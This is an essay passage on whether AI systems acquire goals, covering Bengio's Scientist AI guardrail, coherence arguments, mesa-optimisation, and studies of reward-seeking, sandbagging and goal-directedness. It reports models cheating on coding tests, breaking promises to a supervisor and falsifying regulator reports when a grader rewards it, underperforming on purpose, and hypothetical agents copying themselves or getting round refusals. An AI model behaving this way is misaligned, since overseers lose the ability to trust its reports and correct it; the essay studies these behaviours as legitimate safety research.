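No computer can add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the answer. During training, developers would compare its outputs with what the formulas require, using a fixed set of data and examples that the world model generates. Every consistent question has one correct probability under these formulas, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, more computing power can also help a system find ways to cheat. The network would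 keep no memory from one question to the next.

Bengio and colleagues also want the system to separate what people say from what is true. If the sentence "this bridge is safe" appears in the data, the system records that somebody wrote it and treats the bridge being safe as one possible cause. It can then assign a low probability to a claim that thousands of people have repeated.

They think such a system could do much of the work of science. It would estimate which experiments would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would run them. It could also serve as a *guardrail* that checks agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. If a safety rule is ambiguous, the system considers every plausible interpretation. In the short term, they plan to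 adapt existing language models as guardrails. In the long term, they would build the system from scratch, because a model that learns to imitate people may also pick up their drives.

### The 2026 safety argument

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue this work, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argued formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

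Their main requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training must not reward a predictor, or select it over another, because of what happens in the world when people use its answers. The predictor may still forecast consequences. But developers can't choose between saved versions by seeing which does better after release, which is a demanding rule because companies often choose between versions of a product by trying them on customers.

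The paper then proves an upper limit on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into groups whose members have about the same training error. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

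Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly approves it at 20 separate checks, with a one in ten chance of error at each. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. But errors in a neural network may well not be independent, because one distorted feature could lower all 20 risk estimates at once. Bengio and colleagues also argue that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that would pick out dangerous predictors. They don't measure $R$ or $C$ for a real system, so the theorem shows what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but not that it is true.

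The paper sets requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but gives no finished method. It also does not cover misuse, questions designed to fool the system, or the safety of agents that people build on it.

The predictor also may not report what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches the system's own beliefs. If a system believes a bridge is closed but says it is open, and the bridge is in fact open, its answer is truthful but not honest. Developers who reward true answers may therefore not get honest ones, and they can't look up the system's beliefs to check.

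Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem, because a network could have beliefs that it can't put into words. They reply that a hidden aim would still have to show up as a pattern of wrong risk estimates, which their argument covers. This makes the guarantee depend even more on such patterns being rare.

### Putting a tool in a loop

Just as a loop turns A* into live guidance, a short program can turn a predictor with no goals into an agent:

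1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal $G$.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and start again.

This loop is the agent Karnofsky described, with the tool as its first step. If the predictor is very good at answering such questions, the loop will be very good at achieving $G$. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that users could turn a predictor into an agent this way, on purpose or by accident.

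Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that makes the program skip any action whose predicted risk is too high. In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. For example, an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, so the program withholds it if the limit is less than a doubling. Someone with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures, laws and treaties.

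The loop's goal is in the program's instructions, where people can read it, and if they delete it, the system stops pursuing it. The loop therefore doesn't show that the predictor had a goal all along. A goal that a network acquired in training would be much harder to find and remove, which is why the 2026 design puts any agency that a system needs into code that people can audit.

But the advantage doesn't make every instruction safe. A loop told to "get 10,000 visitors to this website by Friday" can stop on Friday, but one told to "keep increasing the number of visitors" has a goal with no end point. Suppose one possible action is to copy the program to a second server, and the predictor correctly predicts that this would raise the chance of success, because someone might switch off the first. The loop will then make the copy unless a guardrail blocks it. The combined system therefore acts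 to survive, as Bostrom's convergence thesis would suggest, even though the predictor has no goal of surviving.

### Whether agents will outcompete tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will choose agents even if tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. People who ask for driving directions want to reach a destination, and would rather not have to drive. Waiting for human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, and the firm has to remove the person to go any faster.

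People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mainly picked between moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Drexler replies that speed is critical for some decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, but that long-term strategy leaves time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders could lose little by keeping the final choice. Karnofsky had considered people who might build agents to win a race for power. He thought the answer was security measures to stop them, since people that reckless would probably ignore any theory of how to make an agent safe.

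Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

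This argument seems right about the value of choice, but many of the choices it describes take place inside a computation. One of Gwern's examples is *attention*, which lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. A translation program that gives more weight to a difficult word isn't pursuing anything beyond the translation. The intelligence argument therefore gives developers a reason to let systems control their own computation and perhaps their data collection, but this is less than giving them a standing goal about the world.

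Commercial practice so far mostly supports the economic argument. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies had turned by early 2025 to building general agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, uses this announcement to show that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers, no longer as instruments like a microscope. Even Scientist AI fits this market as a companion to other systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a way to watch, judge and block models that the article's readers already run.

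How much a company gains by removing people depends on the work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each attempt, removing that person makes the cycle about 600 times faster when a test takes one second, but makes almost no difference when a test takes a month. Zitnik wants AI systems that can reason about a problem for days or months and revise their hypotheses as results come in, but scientists would still choose which experiments to run.

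These announcements and plans show what companies want to sell and researchers want to build, but they don't show that tools are disappearing. They also concern agents that work on tasks people give them. Customers will clearly pay for a system that keeps trying until the job is done, but they have less obvious reason to pay for one that carries on afterwards. Competition therefore gives more reason to expect systems that persistently pursue the goals they are given than systems with standing goals, except where the job itself has no end, as with increasing a company's profits.

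### Predictions that act on the world

A good predictor of human behaviour has to represent people's goals, including those of people who lie. Gwern thought the risk that this might bring dangerous goals into a tool was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. If a language model continues a con artist's words, its output can deceive the reader as the con artist would.

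In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can predict what a con artist will say without speaking as one, just as a detective can work out what a thief will do next without wanting to steal. The system would treat the con artist's words as evidence about the con artist and estimate separately whether they are true. To do this, it must distinguish what people claim from what is true, even on subjects where it has seen many claims and hardly any established facts. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption that still needs testing.

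The 2025 paper also argues that the system's own theories are unlikely to contain a hidden agenda, because an agenda makes a theory longer and so reduces its weight. This is a good reason to doubt elaborate schemes, but it applies to the theories in the ideal calculation, which the network only approximates.

A predictor with no goals can still affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose depositors react to a system's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 5%, few people withdraw their money and the true probability is 5%. If it publishes 99%, everyone rushes to withdraw and the true probability is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ for the first and $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$ for the second. If training rewards the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, the forecast that causes the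 bank run gets a higher reward.

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove that reward by training only on fixed data that the forecasts can't affect. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and a second copy of the system can check whether releasing the answer would do harm. When several forecasts would each prove accurate, the 2026 design leaves the choice to a program with explicit rules, such as preferring the safest. The program chooses a forecast for its effects, but it follows a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

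A prediction of what would happen if nobody saw it may be wrong once people do see it. A route planner might correctly predict that a side street would be clear without its advice, then send a thousand drivers down it and congest it. Gwern notes that critics regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse in this way, especially in Los Angeles. The planner has no goal for the city's traffic. But if its developers rewarded it for predicting journey times accurately, including those of drivers who followed its advice, it could score better by sending them wherever the traffic was easiest to predict.

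## Reasons to expect capable systems to acquire goals

People who build tools and predictors hope to make systems that can achieve goals without having them. There are several arguments that this will be hard because capable systems tend to end up with goals. If one of these arguments works, it supplies the missing premise in Bostrom's argument about risk. But Bostrom's argument requires a standing goal that reaches far enough into the future to make survival and resources useful, and a system that merely works hard at each task it receives doesn't have one.

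### Avoiding sure losses

Suppose a hotel-booking program prefers the Ambassador to the Bristol, the Bristol to the Continental, and the Continental to the Ambassador. It holds a room at the Ambassador. A reseller offers three swaps in turn, each for a £1 fee: the Ambassador for the Continental, the Continental for the Bristol, and the Bristol for the Ambassador. The program accepts each time and ends up with the room it started with and £3 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

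*Coherence arguments* start from cases like this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes $o$ such that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when $L$ has the higher expected utility:

$$L \succ M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) > \sum_o M(o)\,u(o)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility must meet certain conditions, including that its preferences never run in a circle and that it can compare any two lotteries. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a self-improving AI would want to get rid of preferences that waste its resources, and so would come to act like such an agent. Yudkowsky has made similar arguments. If they are right, it seems that sufficiently advanced AI must have something like a goal.

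Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$ that always picks one definite action, and let utility depend on the whole history $h$ of what happens:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ picks} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

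An agent that follows the policy $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can do better. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises expected utility, but nobody needs to worry about what it will do to twitch more.

The booking program can be defended in the same way. If its utility function gives every completed swap a value of £2, then it paid £3 for £6 worth of swaps and came out ahead. The result is a loss only if we assume that the program's utility depends solely on which room it ends up with and how much money is left. So we can derive a goal about outcomes from the coherence argument only if we assume one at the start. The theorem doesn't require a capable system's preferences to be sensible, so ruling out utility functions about swaps or twitches is an extra assumption, though it may be a reasonable one.

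Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A system that already cares about outcomes, but inconsistently, does worse by its own standards than it could, so it has a reason to become more consistent. This seems right, and it could matter a good deal for a system with several half-formed goals, but it doesn't explain where those goals came from.

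Later philosophical work has made the coherence argument look weaker still. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent can avoid money pumps without maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent has no preference between a room by the sea and a room in the mountains, and a £10 difference in price isn't enough to create one. It might swap a £100 sea room for the mountain room, then swap that for the same sea room at £110. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent has lost £10. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which rules out the second swap. The agent still can't compare sea and mountains, so no utility function represents its preferences, but it can't lose money this way.

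Adam Bales set out the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us about how to model advanced AI. One gap is that, in the hotel case, a program with circular preferences loses nothing if no reseller offers it the three swaps in that order. So advanced AI may be able to avoid exploitation in practice without having consistent preferences about every choice it could conceivably face.

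A system can therefore be coherent without having a lasting or far-reaching goal. For example, a program whose only goal is to find a room for tonight can be perfectly coherent, and so can a program that does nothing.

### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that today's AI is bad at very long projects and doesn't seem to want much, and that these are more or less the same fact. A system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. This definition doesn't require feelings or any particular internal structure. Long projects run into surprises, so a system that reliably completes them must be able to get back on course, which already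 counts as wanting under this definition.

Persistence greatly improves an agent's chance of finishing a long project. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its website to a new host, which takes 50 steps, and each step works 95% of the time. An agent that ignores failures completes all 50 steps correctly with a probability of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the agent detects each failure and retries once, with the same chance of success, only one step in 400 fails both times, and the probability of completing all 50 rises to about 88%. Engineers who select agents for finishing long jobs will strongly favour ones that detect failures and respond to them.

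This is the best argument for pursuit so far, because it ties pursuit to the kind of ability people want. A brilliant planner that stops once it has produced a plan can still fail to get the website moved. If "can achieve goals" means that the system would bring them about in a messy world, then it has to pursue a goal while it has one.

The conclusion applies to the agent only "while it has a goal," so the agent could overcome every obstacle to moving the website and then sit idle until the next request. Soares's definition doesn't distinguish that agent from one that moves the website because it has wanted to run the company's servers all along.

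Grace had raised a more general difficulty a year earlier, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "Goal-directed" behaviour ranges from perfect utility maximisation to much looser patterns of useful behaviour, and the pressures that push AI towards goal-directedness may stop well before the dangerous end of that range. Because these pressures are also limited in strength, we would need to know how goal-directed they would make AI and at what point that becomes dangerous, as well as whether they exist.

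A good builder fits Grace's description. She finishes a house over eighteen months despite late deliveries, a flooded cellar and a bankrupt roofer. She doesn't bribe the inspector or take over the timber yard, and if the client cancels the job, she sends a bill and stops work. By Soares's definition, she wants the house finished. But she wants it within limits, and those limits didn't stop her from becoming a good builder.

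Soares could fairly answer that an AI may not pick up those limits. Suppose the old host refuses the agent's password. The cause could be a typing error, which the agent should get round, or somebody may have decided the agent shouldn't have access. If engineers reward the agent only for moving the website, training treats the two cases the same, and an agent that gets round both scores higher than one that asks. An agent might learn to get round a message telling it to stop in the same way. I don't think the argument settles how often this will happen, since engineers can also penalise agents for ignoring refusals.

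Long tasks therefore give us reason to expect systems to pursue assigned goals eagerly, sometimes too eagerly, but not to have standing goals. The difference shrinks as the tasks get longer, as with the genie told to keep a house clean for ten years.

### What training can leave behind

An AI could also pick up a goal during training that nobody gave it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the classic account of how. Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters until the network scores well. Sometimes the network may score best by running its own search for actions that rate highly on an objective stored inside it. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its internal objective only has to produce good scores in training, so it can differ from the one the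 engineers had in mind. In one of their examples, engineers train an agent to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, and the agent may learn to look for red things instead.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" notes that not everything produced by a search is itself a searcher. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because people designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to keep water in.

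A network that does search need not pursue anything for long. The route-finding algorithm A* searches with an explicit goal test and then stops, and a network could learn to do the same. Learned optimisation would therefore explain how a system comes to contain an objective, but would leave open whether that objective is about the outside world and whether it outlasts the task.

Researchers have found clearer evidence for a related problem, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but uses its competence for something its designers didn't intend. The standard example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, though a habit of running right would produce the same result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a better example, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it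 could do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that went in the wrong order, it kept following and losing points. Following a moving partner takes constant adjustment, so this looks like pursuit of an unintended target and not just a habit.

Training can also produce an unintended proxy without producing a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. It got the right answers this way, but it wasn't trying to achieve anything.

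### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores the model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), were particularly interested in the second tendency, a proxy they call *reward-seeking*.

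Reward seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a computer game that spins in circles collecting points. The boat is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward, so it can't be seeking it. Conversely, a model that seeks reward might pass up a chance to cheat on a programming test because it predicts that the grader would catch it. Evidence of cheating therefore isn't enough to show that a model seeks reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with built-in loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit them without being told to, but a model could learn to do this as a habit, without seeking reward.

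Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader and a model whose goal is to help the user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping. Models often recognise a prompt saying that the grader wants something else as a test, so Højmark and colleagues used training to change what the model they were studying believed. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite, and trained the model on them. The documents covered only what each party liked, and never how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

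Take quotation marks in computer code, which can be single or double without affecting how the program runs. One copy of the model learns that the grader likes single quotes and users like double. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the proportion of programs with single quotes, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - R(\text{grader: double, users: single})$$

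A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows users scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. (For averages over many tests, the researchers used log-odds in place of proportions, because a proportion that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.)

In an earlier version of the experiment, a model learned only that the grader liked something. It often inferred that users would like it too, so it was unclear whether the model was trying to please the grader or the users. Using two parties with opposite tastes solves this problem.

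The researchers applied this method to four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 retrained copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three, though the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. Their choices among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

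They then tried something more serious than punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed in order to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. These are the proportions of trials in which the model broke its promise:

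| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the 9% rate is probably the more striking result. The model could keep a promise, and did so when it believed that the grader would reward doing so. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

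### How much the experiment establishes

Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, and whether longer reasoning gave them more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that neither accounts for the results. The flat results for users against leadership don't rule out the first explanation by themselves. If a model had always favoured the grader and had no preference between users and leadership, its grader gap would grow as it got better at remembering the documents, while the other gap would stay near zero.

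They also tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

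Other evidence points in the same direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a late checkpoint that is asked for a random odd number but answers 4 when the request comes with a stray piece of data that seems to show a grader rewarding even numbers. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. They cite another evaluation, by the independent testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

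*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's for a fair comparison, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

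### Why variety might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough for the model to learn a trick that works only on that kind. With 1,000 kinds, each gets ten attempts, so such a trick can earn at most ten rewards. But working out what the grader checks and doing that can earn a reward on every attempt.

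An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, found this pattern in a toy model. Even if reasoning about reward was very rare at the start, enough variety in training made it dominant by the end. Plotting the variety needed against the initial probability of such reasoning, $p$, gave a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, so the variety needed is about $c\,p^{-k}$ for some constants $c$ and $k$. If $k$ were 1/2, for example, reasoning that was a hundred times rarer would need only ten times as much variety.

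This is a concern because variety in training is also the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. If the coin is in a different place in each level, an agent can no longer succeed just by running to the end. But variety doesn't expose a model that seeks reward, because a model that guesses well what the grader will reward can still score well wherever the coin is.

### How far a reward-seeker's goal reaches

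Reward-seeking is the closest thing in this area to a standing goal. The grader and what it rewards change from task to task, but the model's tendency to seek a high score persists. This tendency is much like the "narrow" goal of collecting reward that Legg and Hutter stipulated for every agent, but Højmark and colleagues tested for it rather than assuming it.

A desire for reward may still be short-term. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task in front of it. Like the household genie, it treats each task separately. It might cheat, lie or tamper with the grader to raise its current score, but it would gain nothing from a more lenient grader on later tasks. A model that wanted as much reward as possible over its whole existence would have reason to survive and to take control of the scoring. The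 o3 experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of model because each trial was a single task. Researchers could test for the difference by offering a model a choice that lowers its score on one task but makes the grader more lenient on the next.

A model might also seek the grader's approval as a means to another goal, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. If a model has a goal that extends beyond the current task, knows that training may change that goal, and expects training to end, then it has a reason to score well until it is safe to stop. In that case, reward-seeking would be a symptom of the far-reaching goal that the risk argument requires. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish this *instrumental* reward-seeking from the *terminal* kind, in which approval is an end in itself. When no grader is present, a model with another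 goal can still pursue it, but a model that wants only approval has nothing to pursue, and its behaviour is hard to predict.

There is a little evidence that a system can seek reward without having wider ambitions. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on. Both models learned to cheat, also cheated on quite different tasks, and sought reward more than before. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model became egregiously misaligned.

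Training can apparently produce a goal that persists across tasks, at least in some models and on some kinds of task. Whether it produces far-reaching goals is still an open question.

### Goals that developers put in on purpose

The simplest reason to expect AI with goals is that developers are trying to build it. This reason doesn't depend on a theorem or on goals arising by accident in training. However, demand is mostly for agents that eagerly pursue the goals they are given.

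Some people will want systems with more far-reaching goals, and they don't need to train a model to get one. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop, the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web and posted on Twitter, and was harmless only because it wasn't capable of much. The goal still came from the user, who could withdraw it by closing the program, but that is less reassuring when the user doesn't want to.

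Ordinary developers' intentions matter mainly because of the training they lead to. To sell an agent that finishes any job, a developer trains it by reinforcement learning on many different jobs, rewarding it for finishing them. The developer intends only that the agent eagerly pursue the goals it is given. But if Apollo Research's prediction is correct, this kind of training favours reward-seeking, so it could leave the agent with a standing goal that nobody intended.

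Developers could try to train that goal out again, but Højmark and colleagues point out that punishing a reward-seeker for bad behaviour may teach it only that this grader punishes that behaviour. They cite earlier work in which training models not to scheme carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. If the bad behaviour disappears from the tests, a developer can't tell from the results whether the model has lost the goal or has only learned what the grader punishes.

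## Measuring goal pursuit separately from capability

A language model may do badly on a test it could pass, like the bored statistician in the Two Coins Game. An ordinary test score reflects both a model's *capability* (what it can do when someone gets it to) and its *propensity* (what it tends to do), so evaluators distinguish the two.

### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it tried.

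A language model may have no intentions at all, so it is hard to say what trying means for one. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model is trying to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output. They suggest a test with two parts: the output should change when the question changes in a way that affects the sum, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when the user writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model whose prompt tells it to output 57 whatever the question would also get the original sum right, but it would fail the first part of the test.

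The evaluator then discards every output where the model wasn't trying and calculates the success rate on the rest. For example, if a model tries to do the addition in 60 out of 100 questions and gets 57 of those right, its success rate is 95%. The 60% separately measures its propensity to try. Harding and Sharadin add that the evidence about ability gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

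Harding and Sharadin's account helps explain the effects of a common kind of safety training, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes models much less likely to write hate speech, but the right prompt or a little further training can bring it back. They conclude that the training changes how often a model tries to write hate speech and mostly leaves its ability to do so intact.

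A model that no prompt could get to try to write hate speech is a problem for the view that a model can do something if it would succeed when it tried. Lehrer's man with the bowl of candy raised a similar problem for the original analysis of ability. It seems natural to say that training has removed the model's ability, even if it would write hate speech if it tried. One possible repair is to ask whether the model is at all likely to attempt anything that would result in hate speech.

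Trying, in this sense, is much less than having a goal. A pocket calculator passes the addition test perfectly.

### Doing badly on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. A model might do it if it predicted that a high score on a hacking test would lead its developers to restrict it. The score would then understate the model's hacking ability.

Harding and Sharadin's two-part test can miss sandbagging. Suppose a model adds correctly and then subtracts one, so it answers 56 to 23 + 34. Its answers depend on the numbers and not the wording, so it counts as trying to add. Since every answer is wrong, the evaluator may conclude that it can't add. By their definition, it still has the ability if it would answer correctly under some other prompt, but somebody has to find that prompt. They accept that behaviour alone can't settle what best explains an output,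 and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

Language models sometimes produce worse work than they can. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as competition entries. Some prompts said that a sponsor would fund a harmful cause if the entry won. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing this part of the prompt. Entries tied to a harmful cause won only 40.5% of decided comparisons against entries with no cause attached, and among grant abstracts they won about 30%. Zhou and Ackerman had filtered out refusals, so the models were doing the task, but less well.

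They say this looks like sandbagging. The result doesn't prove that the models meant to lose, because mentioning a harmful cause might lower the quality of whatever a model writes next. Either way, someone who used these prompts to measure writing ability would underestimate it.

### How much of its ability a model uses

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, scores a model by comparing its performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

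$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average result on the task. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1.

Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking two blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model's towers average 16.5 cm, but would average 17 cm if it fully used its abilities. It therefore achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, for a score of 0.75. A second model is worse at measuring blocks, so its towers could average at most 16.5 cm. If they do average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.

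The formula also distinguishes the bored statistician in the Two Coins Game from the child. The statistician could earn 0.5 a round but earns only 1/3, the same as random guessing, so she scores 0. The child's score is undefined, because a child who used everything they knew would still earn only 1/3, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen readings by 0.2 cm.

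One task was the two-block tower. In another, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, with a one in five chance that an action would go wrong and the same chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined building with measuring.

To estimate full use of the model's capabilities, the researchers tested each skill alone. In the measuring test, for instance, the model only had to report the height of one block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation added errors like those from the measuring test to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. The average of these heights is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the tower task as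 in the measuring test.

Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

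The models finished in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a trait of the model rather than a quirk of one task. Prompts made a limited difference. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built better two-block towers but still fell well short of using its full capability. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, the towers got worse.

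A model might also do worse on a larger task just because the conversation is longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by giving the Gemini models the small tests one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length isn't the whole explanation.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes a model works harder on small tests than on large tasks. If the first model in the tower example had been just as careless in the measuring test, the simulation would have predicted 16.5 cm for full use of its capabilities, and the model would have scored 1 instead of 0.75. A model that deliberately underperformed to the same degree on everything could look perfectly goal-directed.

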